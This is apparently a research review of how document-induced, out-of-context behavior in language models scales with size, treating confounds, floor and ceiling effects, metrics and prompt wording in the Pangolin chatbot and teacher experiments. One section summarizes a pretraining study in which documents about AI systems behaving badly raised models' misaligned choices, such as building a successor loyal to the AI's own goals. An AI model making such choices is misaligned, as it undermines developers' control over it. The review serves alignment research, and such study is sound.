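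The Llama-2 slope is not informative by itself. It extrapolates to a tenfold range from two models that differ in size by less than a factor of two. The order of the two models was also reversed on the capital-city prompts, where the values were 0.35 for the 7B model and 0.46 for the 13B. Fitting a separate level for each family would avoid the false rise, but it needs several sizes per family to be of much use.

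Researchers who test open models are likely to meet this problem, because few families cover a wide range of sizes and it is natural to fill the gaps with models from other families. The extra points make a graph look better supported, but they also make every difference between the developers a possible confound.

### What pretraining text does at a fixed size

The teacher-task gap can't show that pretraining data matters, since so much else differed. Tice and colleagues came much closer to isolating the effect of pretraining data. They pretrained 6.9B models from scratch on the same general web text and varied the part about AI systems.

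Their four models were:

- an unfiltered model, trained on the web text as it was
- a filtered model, for which a blocklist removed documents about AI (9.3% of the pretraining data) and other retained documents took their place
- a model that also trained on synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, amounting to about 1% of the tokens
- a model that also trained on the same proportion of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well

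The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. To test the models, Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to help write 4,174 scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. For example, a scenario might let the AI design its own successor and choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or the AI's own. They told each model that it was an AI assistant, asked it to choose, and averaged the results over eight prompt formats that varied the wording and the order of the options.

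| Model | Misaligned choices, article-sourced questions | Misaligned choices, textbook-sourced questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Added alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues generated synthetic documents for the scenarios behind the article-sourced questions, so a model could have trained on an account of an AI facing much the same choice. They generated none for the textbook-sourced questions. The drop to 6% on the textbook-sourced questions therefore suggests that the alignment documents shifted a general expectation about how AI assistants behave. The misalignment documents did not affect the textbook-sourced questions in this way, since the rate there stayed at 40%.

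For comparing families, the difference between the first two rows matters most. The unfiltered model trained on what people write about AI online, with nothing planted in its data, and this raised its misaligned choices from 31% to 45%, a shift of 0.6 nats in log-odds. That is about three times the whole GPT-3 change on the teacher task, though the tasks are too different for more than a rough comparison. Two developers who scrape the web in different years, or filter it differently, will have different amounts of such text. Someone comparing their models by size would mistake the resulting difference in behavior for a size effect, or for an exception to one.

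This is limited evidence about the teacher task, because a direction-adjusted effect subtracts a control model's log-odds, which should largely remove differences in starting expectations. To matter much there, pretraining data would have to change how strongly a model responds to later training. Tice and colleagues have some evidence that it can. They put all four models through identical post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a base model into an assistant using example conversations and preference data. The model with added misalignment documents had made the most misaligned choices beforehand, but afterwards it made fewer than the unfiltered model, so the same training changed the two by different amounts. However, that training used demonstrations and preferences, and training on descriptions may not work the same way.

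Each condition in the experiment was pretrained with only one random seed, because a run takes about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. The added documents also changed general ability a little. After post-training, the model with alignment documents throughout its training averaged 45% on seven standard benchmarks, against 49% for the unfiltered model. Neither problem easily explains the 36-point gap on the misalignment questions, but the 6-point rise from added misalignment documents is less certain.

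All of these models have 6.9B parameters, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of such documents grows with size. Tice and colleagues say it is unknown how the effect scales, but they cite earlier work by others suggesting that pretraining has a stronger influence on larger models.

### Size is not clean within a family either

Keeping to one family removes many of these differences, but the most common one that remains is the amount of training text. The Chinchilla rule, a widely used guideline for using computing power efficiently, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who follows it gives a 4B model four times as much text as a 1B model, so any difference between the two could come from either the parameters or the text.

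Training every size on the same text doesn't fully solve the problem. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of several sizes on one public corpus, with token budgets from 10 billion to 320 billion. They then gave the 1B and 4B models the same further training on mathematical text and 100,000 worked problems. The scores below are the share of math problems for which the most common of 16 answers was right. The last row follows from pretraining compute being roughly proportional to parameters times tokens.

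| What the two models have in common | 1B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion pretraining tokens each | 14.1% | 13.2% |
| 160 billion pretraining tokens each | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| 20 tokens per parameter (20 and 80 billion) | about 8% | 13.2% |
| Equal computing power (320 and 80 billion) | 16.1% | 13.2% |

Depending on the row, the larger model is slightly worse, almost twice as good, or moderately better. Qi and colleagues conclude that extra size helps only once the model has been trained on enough text. These results are for math performance rather than document-induced behavior, but acting on a description depends on general skills that presumably follow the same pattern.

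Every GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion tokens, so a 350M model got about 860 tokens per parameter and the 175B model got 1.7, around a twelfth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. *From Words to Watts* (2023) reports that Meta's LLaMA 65B trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about 22 per parameter. The largest GPT-3 model therefore had too little text for its size, and a trend measured across the family probably understates what the extra parameters could do with enough text. This applies to both the rise in the chatbot experiment and the nearly flat line in the teacher experiment.

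A small model may also be derived from a larger one, either by pruning, which removes parts of the larger model, or by distillation, which trains the small model to reproduce the larger one's outputs. Either way, the small model inherits some of what the larger one learned in its own, possibly longer, pretraining. This would tend to flatten a size trend by making small models behave more like large ones.

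Post-training is another remaining confound. Many models are released only in post-trained form, and a developer may post-train different sizes differently. The reversal that Tice and colleagues saw suggests that such differences could affect the results. Base models are the safer choice for comparing sizes when the developer releases them.

### The GPT-3 sizes are estimates, and the models are gone

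Even the model sizes plotted in the 2023 experiments are partly guesswork, because OpenAI sold ada, babbage, curie and davinci without stating how many parameters they had. Meinke and Evans, for example, give two different figures for the smallest.

The usual size figures for ada, babbage, curie and davinci come from *gpt3 model sizes*, a post by EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. EleutherAI ran the four models on standard benchmarks and compared their scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible sentence endings, ada scored 43.4% and the paper's 350M model 43.6%. Babbage scored 54.5% against 54.7% for the 1.3B model, curie 68.5% against 67.4% for the 6.7B model, and davinci 78.1% against 78.9% for the 175B model. EleutherAI calls this evidence suggestive but not ironclad, and notes that OpenAI was probably still finetuning the models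 it sold.

There is some confirmation for the sizes of the three larger models. A user in *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an OpenAI page that lists davinci at 175B, curie at 6.7B and babbage at 1B, and leaves ada out. The same user had found different sizes in an academic paper, with ada at 2.7B, babbage at 6.7B and curie at 13B. Those sizes are unlikely, because the 2.7B model in the GPT-3 paper scored 62.8% on HellaSwag, far above EleutherAI's score for ada.

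The uncertainty about model sizes can't change the direction of the trend, because the order of the models is the same under all the size estimates. The slope of the teacher effect across GPT-3 stays at 0.10 nats per tenfold increase in size if ada is 0.33B instead of 0.4B, and rises to 0.15 with the larger and probably wrong sizes.

If the API models are the ones in the GPT-3 paper, their pretraining learning rate falls from $3.0\times10^{-4}$ for the 350M model to $0.6\times10^{-4}$ for the 175B one. The multiplier Berglund and colleagues used for every model would then have given the smallest a finetuning rate five times that of the largest, which would partly offset the twelvefold difference in width.

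Outside researchers can't check any of this on the original models because OpenAI has withdrawn them. OpenAI replaced them with babbage-002 and davinci-002. Meinke and Evans tried the teacher task on davinci-002 and got an effect of 0.46 ± 0.39 nats, compared with 0.69 ± 0.24 nats for the original davinci. Four runs per model are too few to tell whether the two differ.

Developers have also been unable to start new finetuning runs on either replacement since 28 October 2024, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired products, and OpenAI scheduled both models for shutdown on 28 September 2026. It is also phasing out self-serve finetuning altogether, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs after 6 January 2027. Outside researchers will have to use models with publicly downloadable weights for future size comparisons.

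### Newer models may already know about Pangolin

Berglund and colleagues published the paper and code for the chatbot experiment in 2023, after the models they tested had been pretrained. This is a problem for reruns on current open models, because a model pretrained on web text from late 2023 onwards may have trained on the paper, discussions of it, or the data files, all of which link Pangolin with German.

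It is unclear how many of the descriptions appeared in the models' pretraining data, but any that did could exaggerate a size trend. Larger models tend to retain more from documents that appear only a few times in pretraining. If they learned some of the descriptions that way, they will score higher after finetuning for reasons unrelated to the finetuning documents, and the rise with size will look steeper than it should.

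An easy test is to ask each model before finetuning what Pangolin does and to run the normal test prompts. Berglund and colleagues had this baseline only for the 175B model, and a rerun would need it at every size. A cleaner solution is to invent new chatbot names and reassign the habits. This removes the specific answers but not general knowledge of the experiment's design, such as the idea that a model should act out a chatbot's description.

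### Suites that hold the data fixed

A few groups have built model families to compare sizes, or have at least trained every size on the same amount of text. The ranges below run from the smallest model to the largest.

| Suite | Sizes | Range | What stays the same across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | 8, from 125M to 175B | 1,400-fold | Token count |
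| XGLM, in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* | 4, from 564M to 7.5B | 13-fold | Maximum token count (500 billion) |
| *Pythia* | 8, from 70M to 12B | 170-fold | Data and the order of the data |
| EvoLM | 3, from 0.5B to 4B | 8-fold | Corpus, architecture and a choice of token counts |

Pythia, also from EleutherAI, is the best fit for a study of document-induced behavior. EleutherAI trained every size on the same documents in the same order and released the data, so an experimenter can search it for anything resembling the test. It also trained a second copy of the suite on a deduplicated version of the data. Running the experiment on both copies would show whether a trend persists after a modest change in pretraining data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have already used Pythia to study out-of-context learning, so the smaller models have at least some ability to do it.

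Pythia's drawback is that its largest model has only 12B parameters, so the suite doesn't cover the jump to 175B that the 2023 chatbot result partly depends on. Because the training data are the same for every model, the 12B model also trained on about 170 times fewer tokens per parameter than the 70M model. If the pattern in EvoLM holds more widely, Pythia's larger models may perform worse than models of their size could.

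EvoLM can address that problem because Qi and colleagues varied token count separately from model size. An experimenter could run the same descriptions on the 1B and 4B models at 80 billion and 160 billion tokens and see whether the size effect appears only at the higher token count. But a fourfold range in size is far too narrow for a forecast about much larger models.

OLMo, an open family from the research institute AI2, includes larger models. Its third generation has 32B models, and Tice and colleagues reused its post-training data. OLMo's training data is open, but an experimenter would need to confirm that each size was trained on the same tokens before treating the family as a controlled suite.

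Repeating the Tice experiment at several model sizes would control the pretraining data directly. Training its four 6.9B models took about 80,000 H100 hours in total. Training four models ten times as large on the same number of tokens would take around 800,000 hours, not counting repeat runs with different seeds.

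## When do scores near zero or near perfect hide or create a trend?

A test can miss a real difference between two models when both score near the lowest possible value (a floor effect) or the highest (a ceiling effect). Suppose one model answers in German once in a thousand tries and another once in a hundred. On a test of 100 questions, each will probably answer in German at most twice, although the second model is ten times as likely to do so on any given question.

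Scores near zero or near perfect can also distort the shape of a trend. A steady improvement that starts far below what the test can register will look flat and then rise suddenly, and one that nears the top of the scale will seem to level off. The chatbot experiment has tasks at both ends of the scale, and its headline figure averages over them.

### What the seven-task average contains

In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues give each model's score on each of the seven chatbots. The table shows these scores as percentages, with the GPT-3 scores rounded to the nearest ten points, as in the paper. The last two rows contain averages recomputed from the rows above.

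| Described habit | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in German | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Answers incorrectly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recites a fixed phrase | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 76 | 98 |
| Gives the calling code | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the sentiment | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Extracts the name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
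| Gives the antonym | 0 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 51 | 31 |
| Average of all seven | 10 | 13 | 29 | 36 | 22 | 23 |
| Average without the fixed phrase | 2 | 2 | 18 | 25 | 13 | 11 |

Two of the tasks score near zero at every GPT-3 size, so they add almost nothing to the average and weaken any trend the other five show. Even the smallest model recites the fixed phrase 60% of the time, and this task makes up most of the average for the two smallest models. The phrase appears in the training descriptions, so a model only has to reproduce words it has trained on. Other tasks ask for the antonym of a given adjective or the code for a given country, which no description contains.

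Without the fixed phrase, scores still rise across GPT-3, but the two smallest models are level at about 2%. The phrase accounted for all of the increase from 10% to 13% between them. Antonyms and calling codes together supply about 70% of the total gain from the smallest model to the largest. Both tasks stay at zero up to 1.3B and reach 40% at 6.7B. The smooth-looking climb in the published average therefore comes largely from one task approaching its ceiling and two others rising from zero.

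For LLaMA, removing the phrase turns a rise of about one point into a fall of about two. Between 7B and 13B, the sentiment score rose by 20 points and the antonym score fell by 20, so those changes cancel. The remaining difference comes mostly from the 7B model's 9% score on German.

Rounding does not explain the GPT-3 result. Berglund and colleagues also list the seven-task averages to the nearest point, and subtracting the phrase's contribution gives roughly 2%, 3%, 19% and 27%. Rounding errors could not reverse the order of the two largest models or close the gap between them and the two smallest, though the order of the two smallest is uncertain. The scores of the two smallest also can't be distinguished from no effect, since grading noise alone was probably enough to produce the 175B model's 6% in the runs without paraphrases.

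The two-point fall for LLaMA is much weaker evidence. The scores are averages of three runs, and the paper doesn't report the spread for individual tasks. If each score is based on about 300 answers, random variation in the answers alone makes the difference uncertain by about a point, and variation between finetuning runs adds to that. The safe reading is that the LLaMA comparison shows no trend in either direction.

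The fixed phrase is still worth including. It is the only one of the seven tasks where a lack of skill can't explain a low score, since every model can presumably write that sentence. Its rise from 60% to 100% is arguably the clearest sign in the table that larger models are better at connecting a chatbot's name with its description (or, since training lasted one epoch, at learning the connection quickly). The other six tasks also require a skill, so averaging them with the fixed phrase mixes two different quantities. The paper would have been clearer with two separate curves.

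### When a model can't do the task at all

A competence floor arises when a small model fails because it couldn't do the task even with the instruction in its prompt, for example because it knows no calling codes. If a larger model knows them, its higher score reflects knowledge from pretraining.

Berglund and colleagues take the view that their trend splits into an in-context part, which is how well a model does the task when told to, and a purely out-of-context part. One way to write this is

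$$A_{\text{out}} = R \times A_{\text{in}}$$

where $A_{\text{out}}$ is accuracy after training on the descriptions, $A_{\text{in}}$ is the in-context baseline, and $R$ is the share of the model's demonstrated skill that the descriptions bring out. If $R$ were constant, the whole rise would be a rise in skill. If $R$ grew with size, larger models would also be better at acting on what they had learned. In their data, $R$ did neither consistently.

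The ratio $R$ is fragile when scores are near zero, because a few answers can change it a lot. If a small model scores 5% in context and 2% out of context on 100 questions, $R$ is 0.4, and two more correct answers out of context would double it to 0.8. $R$ also comes from averages over all seven tasks, so a model that acts on one description perfectly and ignores another gets the same $R$ as a model that acts on both half the time.

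The in-context baseline reflects both a base model's skill and its ability to infer what to do from the instruction-following examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at both. If the smallest models could do some tasks but didn't infer that they should, the baseline understates their skill and makes their $R$ too high, which would hide real growth in $R$ with size.

A per-task comparison would help a great deal, because some of the zeros in the table clearly don't come from models being unable to do the task. In the harder variant that referred to a chatbot by an alias, GPT-3 models answered most test questions in German under one prompt. They can write German, so the zeros in the German row must come from the documents or the wording of the test. The LLaMA zeros on calling codes are also suspicious, because LLaMA 13B beats GPT-3 175B on most general benchmarks and is unlikely to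 know no calling codes when a 6.7B GPT-3 model knows enough to score 40%.

Berglund and colleagues also chose the replication's tasks by competence. They dropped the tasks that curie, the 6.7B model, did badly in context, and kept its best task from each remaining category. This is a sensible way to avoid a test on which every model scores zero, but it also shapes the trend across model sizes.

Suppose each task has a minimum model size below which no model can do it, and these minimums are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1B to 1,000B parameters.

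| Share of tasks a model can do | 0.4B | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 15% | 28% | 46% | 81% |
| Only tasks the 6.7B model can do | 33% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

Selecting tasks by the middle model's performance more than doubles the rise between 0.4B and 6.7B and removes the rise above 6.7B. Real tasks don't have such clean thresholds, but the bias should be in the same direction. Picking the 6.7B model's best task in each category adds another distortion, since the model will have done unusually well on some of those tasks by chance. The replication therefore weakly supports a steep rise among the smaller models, and it may understate the gain from 6.7B to 175B. Selecting by the smallest model's performance would have left only tasks that every size could do.

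### Why the recall curve goes flat

Recall scores have a ceiling problem rather than a floor problem. On Berglund and colleagues' test, which only required a keyword in the answer, every model size reached the top score with enough training documents. A plot of final recall against model size would be flat, and a reader could take this as evidence that model size doesn't matter for learning descriptions.

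Similar near-perfect scores only show that the test was too easy to separate the models by that point. Larger models still reached those scores with fewer documents. The number of documents a model needs to reach, say, 50% recall would be a better quantity to plot because it has no ceiling.

The flat recall scores also don't show how well models act on the descriptions, which still varied with size. Measuring only recall would have shown no size trend, and measuring only action would not have shown whether the small models had failed to learn the descriptions or failed to use them.

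### Accuracy and log-odds

Meinke and Evans avoided floors and ceilings by measuring a change in log-odds instead of counting correct answers. A log-odds scale has no lowest or highest value, but the same shift changes the probability by a different number of percentage points depending on the starting point. In the teacher task, the descriptions shifted the largest GPT-3 model by about half a nat. This table shows where a shift of that size takes a model from different starting probabilities.

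| Starting probability | After a shift of 0.5 nats | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 29% | 9 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 |

If the baseline changes with model size, an effect that is constant in nats appears as a trend in accuracy. This can happen with document-induced behavior because models of different sizes may not be equally likely to show the described behavior before training on the documents.

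It is easy to make mistakes when converting between nats and probabilities. Meinke and Evans describe their 0.58-nat effect on medical advice as a move from 1% to 3%, but that move would take about 1.1 nats. The conversion is difficult partly because the same average shift in nats can produce different average changes in probability. If half the prompts shifted by 1.16 nats and half not at all, the average shift would still be 0.58 nats, but the average probability would rise from 1% to about 2.1%.

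Log-odds also become unstable at the extremes, where they are supposed to help. In one check on Llama-2 7B, Meinke and Evans put the teacher's name before the gender, so they had to generate 1,000 profiles per country and count the genders. For some countries, every profile had the same gender. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so they capped the probability at 99.9%, or 6.9 nats. A cap of 99.99% would have given 9.2 nats. This arbitrary choice could therefore move a single country's result by 2.3 nats, while the average effect in this check was 0.87.

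The difference in scale doesn't explain why the two papers disagree. Converted to log-odds, the chatbot averages of 10% for the smallest GPT-3 model and 37% for the largest are about 1.7 nats apart, while the teacher effect differed by only 0.2 nats between the same two models. The conversion is rough, since the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds, but the gap between 1.7 and 0.2 is too wide for that to matter. Converting a published accuracy also can't recover how close each wrong reply was to being right, because the scoring recorded only right or wrong.

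### Do sharp metrics create jumps?

That loss of information underlies a wider dispute about emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and then appear suddenly in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

Their model starts from the observation that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly with size. Take the error per token to be $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

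$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

If a reply counts as correct only when all $L$ of its tokens are right, and the tokens are independent, accuracy is $p(N)^L$. Raising a number below one to a power pushes small values much closer to zero than large ones. The table shows this for a five-token reply, using invented values of $\alpha = -0.3$ and an error of one nat per token for the smallest model.

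| Model size | Chance that each token is right | Average tokens right, out of 5 | Chance that the whole reply is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4B | 37% | 1.8 | 0.7% |
| 1.3B | 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 6.7B | 65% | 3.3 | 12% |
| 175B | 85% | 4.3 | 45% |

The third column climbs steadily, while the last one looks as if the ability appears only in larger models. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would score exactly zero about half the time, and the experimenter might conclude that it couldn't do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues count such small test sets as a second cause of apparent jumps.

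"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether the choice of metric can make steady improvement look sudden. It uses the same four GPT-3 sizes as the chatbot experiment, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match accuracy, performance on longer answers stayed low and then rose sharply as model size increased. Scoring the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. The paper also reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, used one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

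Most of the chatbot tasks use all-or-nothing scoring, so the argument plausibly applies to them, but the version that assumes independent tokens fits them badly. The fixed phrase requires a long exact match, yet small models get it right more often than any other task, because a model that has begun the sentence will nearly always finish it. Likewise, a reply that starts in German will continue in German. The relevant threshold for these tasks is probably at the first word or two. If an experimenter always takes the model's most probable reply, as Berglund and colleagues did for the in-context baseline, a model choosing between one English reply and one German reply will score 0% when the German reply has a probability of 45% and 100% when it has a probability of 55%.

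Several researchers think the mirage argument goes too far. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide whether a BIG-Bench result was emergent. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula would give 8.5, which is below the cutoff, although most people would call the last step a jump.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pretrained more than 30 models, from 300M to 32B parameters, on one fixed corpus and tested them on 12 datasets. Performance depended almost entirely on a model's pretraining loss (how badly it predicts its training text), regardless of its size. On eight datasets, performance improved smoothly from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in English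 and Chinese, performance stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous metrics, including the probability a model gave to the correct option, and still found the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. On a four-option question, for example, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that spreads its confidence evenly has a better score of 0.75, although its accuracy is also no better than chance.

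The disagreement is about whether a smoothly improving quantity always underlies a jump. If so, small models have a weak version of the behavior that a better metric will detect. But if Du and colleagues are right about some tasks, small models can be at a true floor, and changing the metric won't help. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the case for continuous measures but still reports discontinuous changes. The textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats whether emergence is sudden as contested.

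Meinke and Evans point out that nobody knows how to tell in advance which metric will be smooth. A metric found after the large model has been tested is of little use for forecasting. Sometimes the sharp metric matters more. A model that has become slightly more likely to exploit a safety test, but never does, poses a different practical problem from a model that does it half the time.

I think the chatbot experiment's results most likely reflect both a real competence threshold and an effect hidden by scores near zero. Antonyms and calling codes need knowledge that small models may lack, which could explain part of the jump between 1.3B and 6.7B. The German task looks much more like a hidden effect, because the same models produced German under another prompt.

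### Getting scores off the floor

The easiest improvement is to ask more questions. A test of 100 questions can't measure a nonzero rate below 1%, and it takes about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once if it occurs 0.5% of the time. Berglund and colleagues sampled on that scale in a later experiment, which measured how often a chatbot described as Spanish-speaking used Spanish. The rate was about 0.01% at first and 0.15% after further training, and both would have been zeros on the main test.

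Graded metrics give more information per question. For Pangolin, an experimenter could compare the probability of a German reply with that of an English reply of the same meaning, before and after training on the descriptions. For Quokka, the probability of the whole phrase would distinguish between models that all recite it. But a graded metric can also pick up effects that have little to do with acting on a description. For example, documents full of the word "German" might make German words slightly more likely in any context. A control chatbot described as replying in a different language would reveal this. Meinke and Evans took the same approach when they balanced descriptions pointing to men and to women.

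Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, can also magnify a weak effect. Berglund and colleagues finetuned two versions of LLaMA 7B on documents that differed only in whether they included the descriptions of Pangolin. They then rewarded each version for positive film reviews and, without saying so in the prompt, gave a reward about ten times larger for replies in German. After 500 updates, the version trained on the descriptions replied in German 88% of the time, while the other never discovered the larger reward. This method is sensitive for detecting that a behavior has become possible, but less good for measuring how strong the behavior is, because the outcome depends on whether a German reply turns up early enough for the reward to reinforce it.

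The choice of tasks matters as much as the metric. A good set would include some tasks that the smallest model can do in context, so that lack of ability can't explain its failures, and some that are hard enough that the largest model doesn't score near perfect. Reporting each task separately, next to its in-context score and the score of an untrained model of the same size, would let readers see which tasks produce the trend.

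The documents themselves can also cause a floor. In *Some quick follow up experiments to Taken out of context*, Miles Turpin reran the chatbot experiment, mostly on OpenAI's davinci-002, and had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions in much more varied forms, such as poems and reports. German rose from 0% to 20%, and names and sentiment gained about 8 points each. Calling codes gained "+70%", which, if it means points, implies a starting score of 30% or less. The other tasks didn't improve, and adding more rewrites made no further difference. At least one zero in the original table therefore came from the documents and not from a limit of the model.

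Turpin also found that the original scoring gave full credit to replies like "The calling code is +61", in which the model restates the task before answering and so gets a hint. Berglund and colleagues had checked ten replies per task and found none that recited a description before answering, but they evidently didn't count replies of this kind. When Turpin accepted only the bare answer, accuracy fell from 34% to 17%. He recovered the loss mainly by adding two example exchanges to the prompt, one with Raccoon giving an antonym and one with Quokka reciting its phrase. If both were still among the tested chatbots, some of the recovery came from demonstrations in the prompt.

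Neither change has been tried across a full range of sizes, and either could alter the trend. Varied documents might raise the small models' scores above zero and flatten the trend, or help only models that already have the skill and make it steeper. Turpin's one comparison between sizes used six invented tasks, such as naming the month of a holiday or replying with a much larger number. Curie did no better than a model that had never trained on the descriptions, while the larger model improved on two of the six, probably the two easiest. He gives no in-context scores for these tasks, so curie may have been unable to do them, may have failed to act on the descriptions, or may have improved too little for the scoring to detect.

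## How much does the trend depend on the wording of the test prompt?

Rewording a test prompt takes little effort because it requires no new finetuning. Berglund and colleagues tried seven versions of the prompt on their four GPT-3 models. Changing the wording shifted the largest model's score by more than changing the model size across its full range did, but the largest model scored highest on every version.

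### Seven prompts for the same chatbots

All seven prompts give the chatbot's name and a question but don't mention its habit. The default, Simple v2, states the question the chatbot has received, then repeats the name with a colon for the model to continue. Simple v1 labels the question as input and puts the name after it. The Python prompt imitates code. In its first line, another assistant correctly adds 83 and 11, and the second line passes the user's question to Pangolin.

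Two prompts are named after chain of thought (CoT), in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Weak CoT presents the user's question and asks how Pangolin would respond. Strong CoT uses the same format as the auxiliary demonstrations in the finetuning data. It tells the model that it is Pangolin and leaves room for a line of thinking before the spoken reply. The last two versions add a worked example to the start of the Weak CoT and Python prompts, showing an auxiliary chatbot behaving as described.

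The table shows average accuracy over the seven chatbots, in percent. The last column is the difference between the 175B and 0.4B models.

| Test prompt | 0.4B | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CoT | 14 | 18 | 20 | 42 | 28 |
| Simple v2 (default) | 10 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 27 |
| Weak CoT | 9 | 14 | 19 | 34 | 25 |
| Simple v1 | 9 | 13 | 16 | 29 | 20 |
| Python | 0 | 1 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
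| Weak CoT with worked example | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Python with worked example | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The 175B model scored from 5% to 42% depending on the prompt, a range of 37 points, while the biggest gap between the smallest and largest models on any one prompt was 28 points. Comparing models tested on different prompts could therefore reverse the trend. For example, the 6.7B model scored 29% on the default prompt, higher than the 175B model's 19% on the Python prompt.

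For a fixed prompt, accuracy generally rises with model size. The 175B model scores highest on all seven prompts, and accuracy rises at every step in size on the five prompts without a worked example. Berglund and colleagues' claim that the scaling is robust to the choice of prompt holds for those five. On four of them, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1.4 to 1.7 nats from the smallest model to the largest. The rise can't be calculated for the fifth, the Python prompt, because the smallest model scored zero.

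The shape of the trend is much less stable. With Strong CoT, 22 of the 28 points of the rise come between 6.7B and 175B, whereas with the default prompt more than half of the rise comes between 1.3B and 6.7B. An experimenter who could only test models up to 6.7B would measure a rise of 6 points with Strong CoT and 19 with the default prompt, and would make very different forecasts.

Berglund and colleagues meant the worked example as a hint, but it lowered every score on the Weak CoT prompt and the two larger models' scores on the Python prompt, and the scores no longer followed model size. The order means little when scores are this close to the untrained 175B model's 2% (a floor effect). Berglund and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a base model may continue the prompt's pattern and repeat the example's task instead of the described habit. That would also fit Turpin's opposite result,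 where adding two examples helped, since his examples came from chatbots that may have been among those he was testing.

Agreement across prompts is also weaker evidence than agreement across separate experiments would be. The prompts are used only at test time, so all seven presumably tested the same finetuned models. If the shared learning rate happened to suit the 175B model, it would have raised that model's score on every prompt.

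### When the prompt does not name the chatbot

Wording mattered even more in the two-hop variant, where the prompt replaces the chatbot's name with an alias such as "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". To make success possible, Berglund and colleagues added 2,000 documents linking names to aliases and 150 demonstrations that used aliases, bringing the total to 5,300 documents.

Scores were close to zero nearly everywhere except on the German task (Pangolin) with the Simple v1 prompt, where GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions. A single task with more than half its answers right adds over 7 points to a seven-task average, so the average on that prompt mostly reflects the German task. Without that task, only the default and Weak CoT prompts gave any success, and on Weak CoT only the largest model improved. Depending on the prompt, the same four models could therefore score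 zero at every size or succeed only at 175B.

Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German replies. Counting German replies when the prompt uses another chatbot's alias would test this by showing whether the documents had made German more likely regardless of the prompt.

### How choosing a prompt can favor one size

Experimenters usually settle on one prompt before they report a trend, and how they choose it can change the slope. Berglund and colleagues tuned the Weak CoT prompt on test questions and wrote the others without tuning. But they chose Simple v2 over Simple v1 as the default partly because it scored better, and also because it was simple and didn't encourage the model to recite the description first. That choice raised the score by 8 points for the 175B model and 13 for the 6.7B model, but by only 1 point for each of the two smallest,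 so the gap between the smallest and largest models widened from 20 points to 27.

The size of this bias depends on whether the same prompts work well for every model. Suppose an experimenter tries $k$ prompts on the largest model and uses the best one for all sizes. If scores vary equally across prompts at each size and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected false gap is

$$\text{false gap} = (1-\rho)\,\sigma\,m_k$$

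where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across prompts, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts, and $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.35 for seven draws). With invented values of $\sigma = 6$ points and $\rho = 0.5$, the best of seven prompts creates a gap of 4 points between two equally good models. Tuning on the smallest model instead would create a false fall.

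In the GPT-3 table, the correlation across prompts between the 175B model and each of the others is between 0.82 and 0.93, which helps explain why the order of the sizes stays the same when the prompt changes. Much of that correlation comes from the Python and worked-example prompts, which work badly for every model. On the four prompts that worked best, the correlation between the 175B and 6.7B models is only about 0.45, though four prompts are too few for a reliable estimate.

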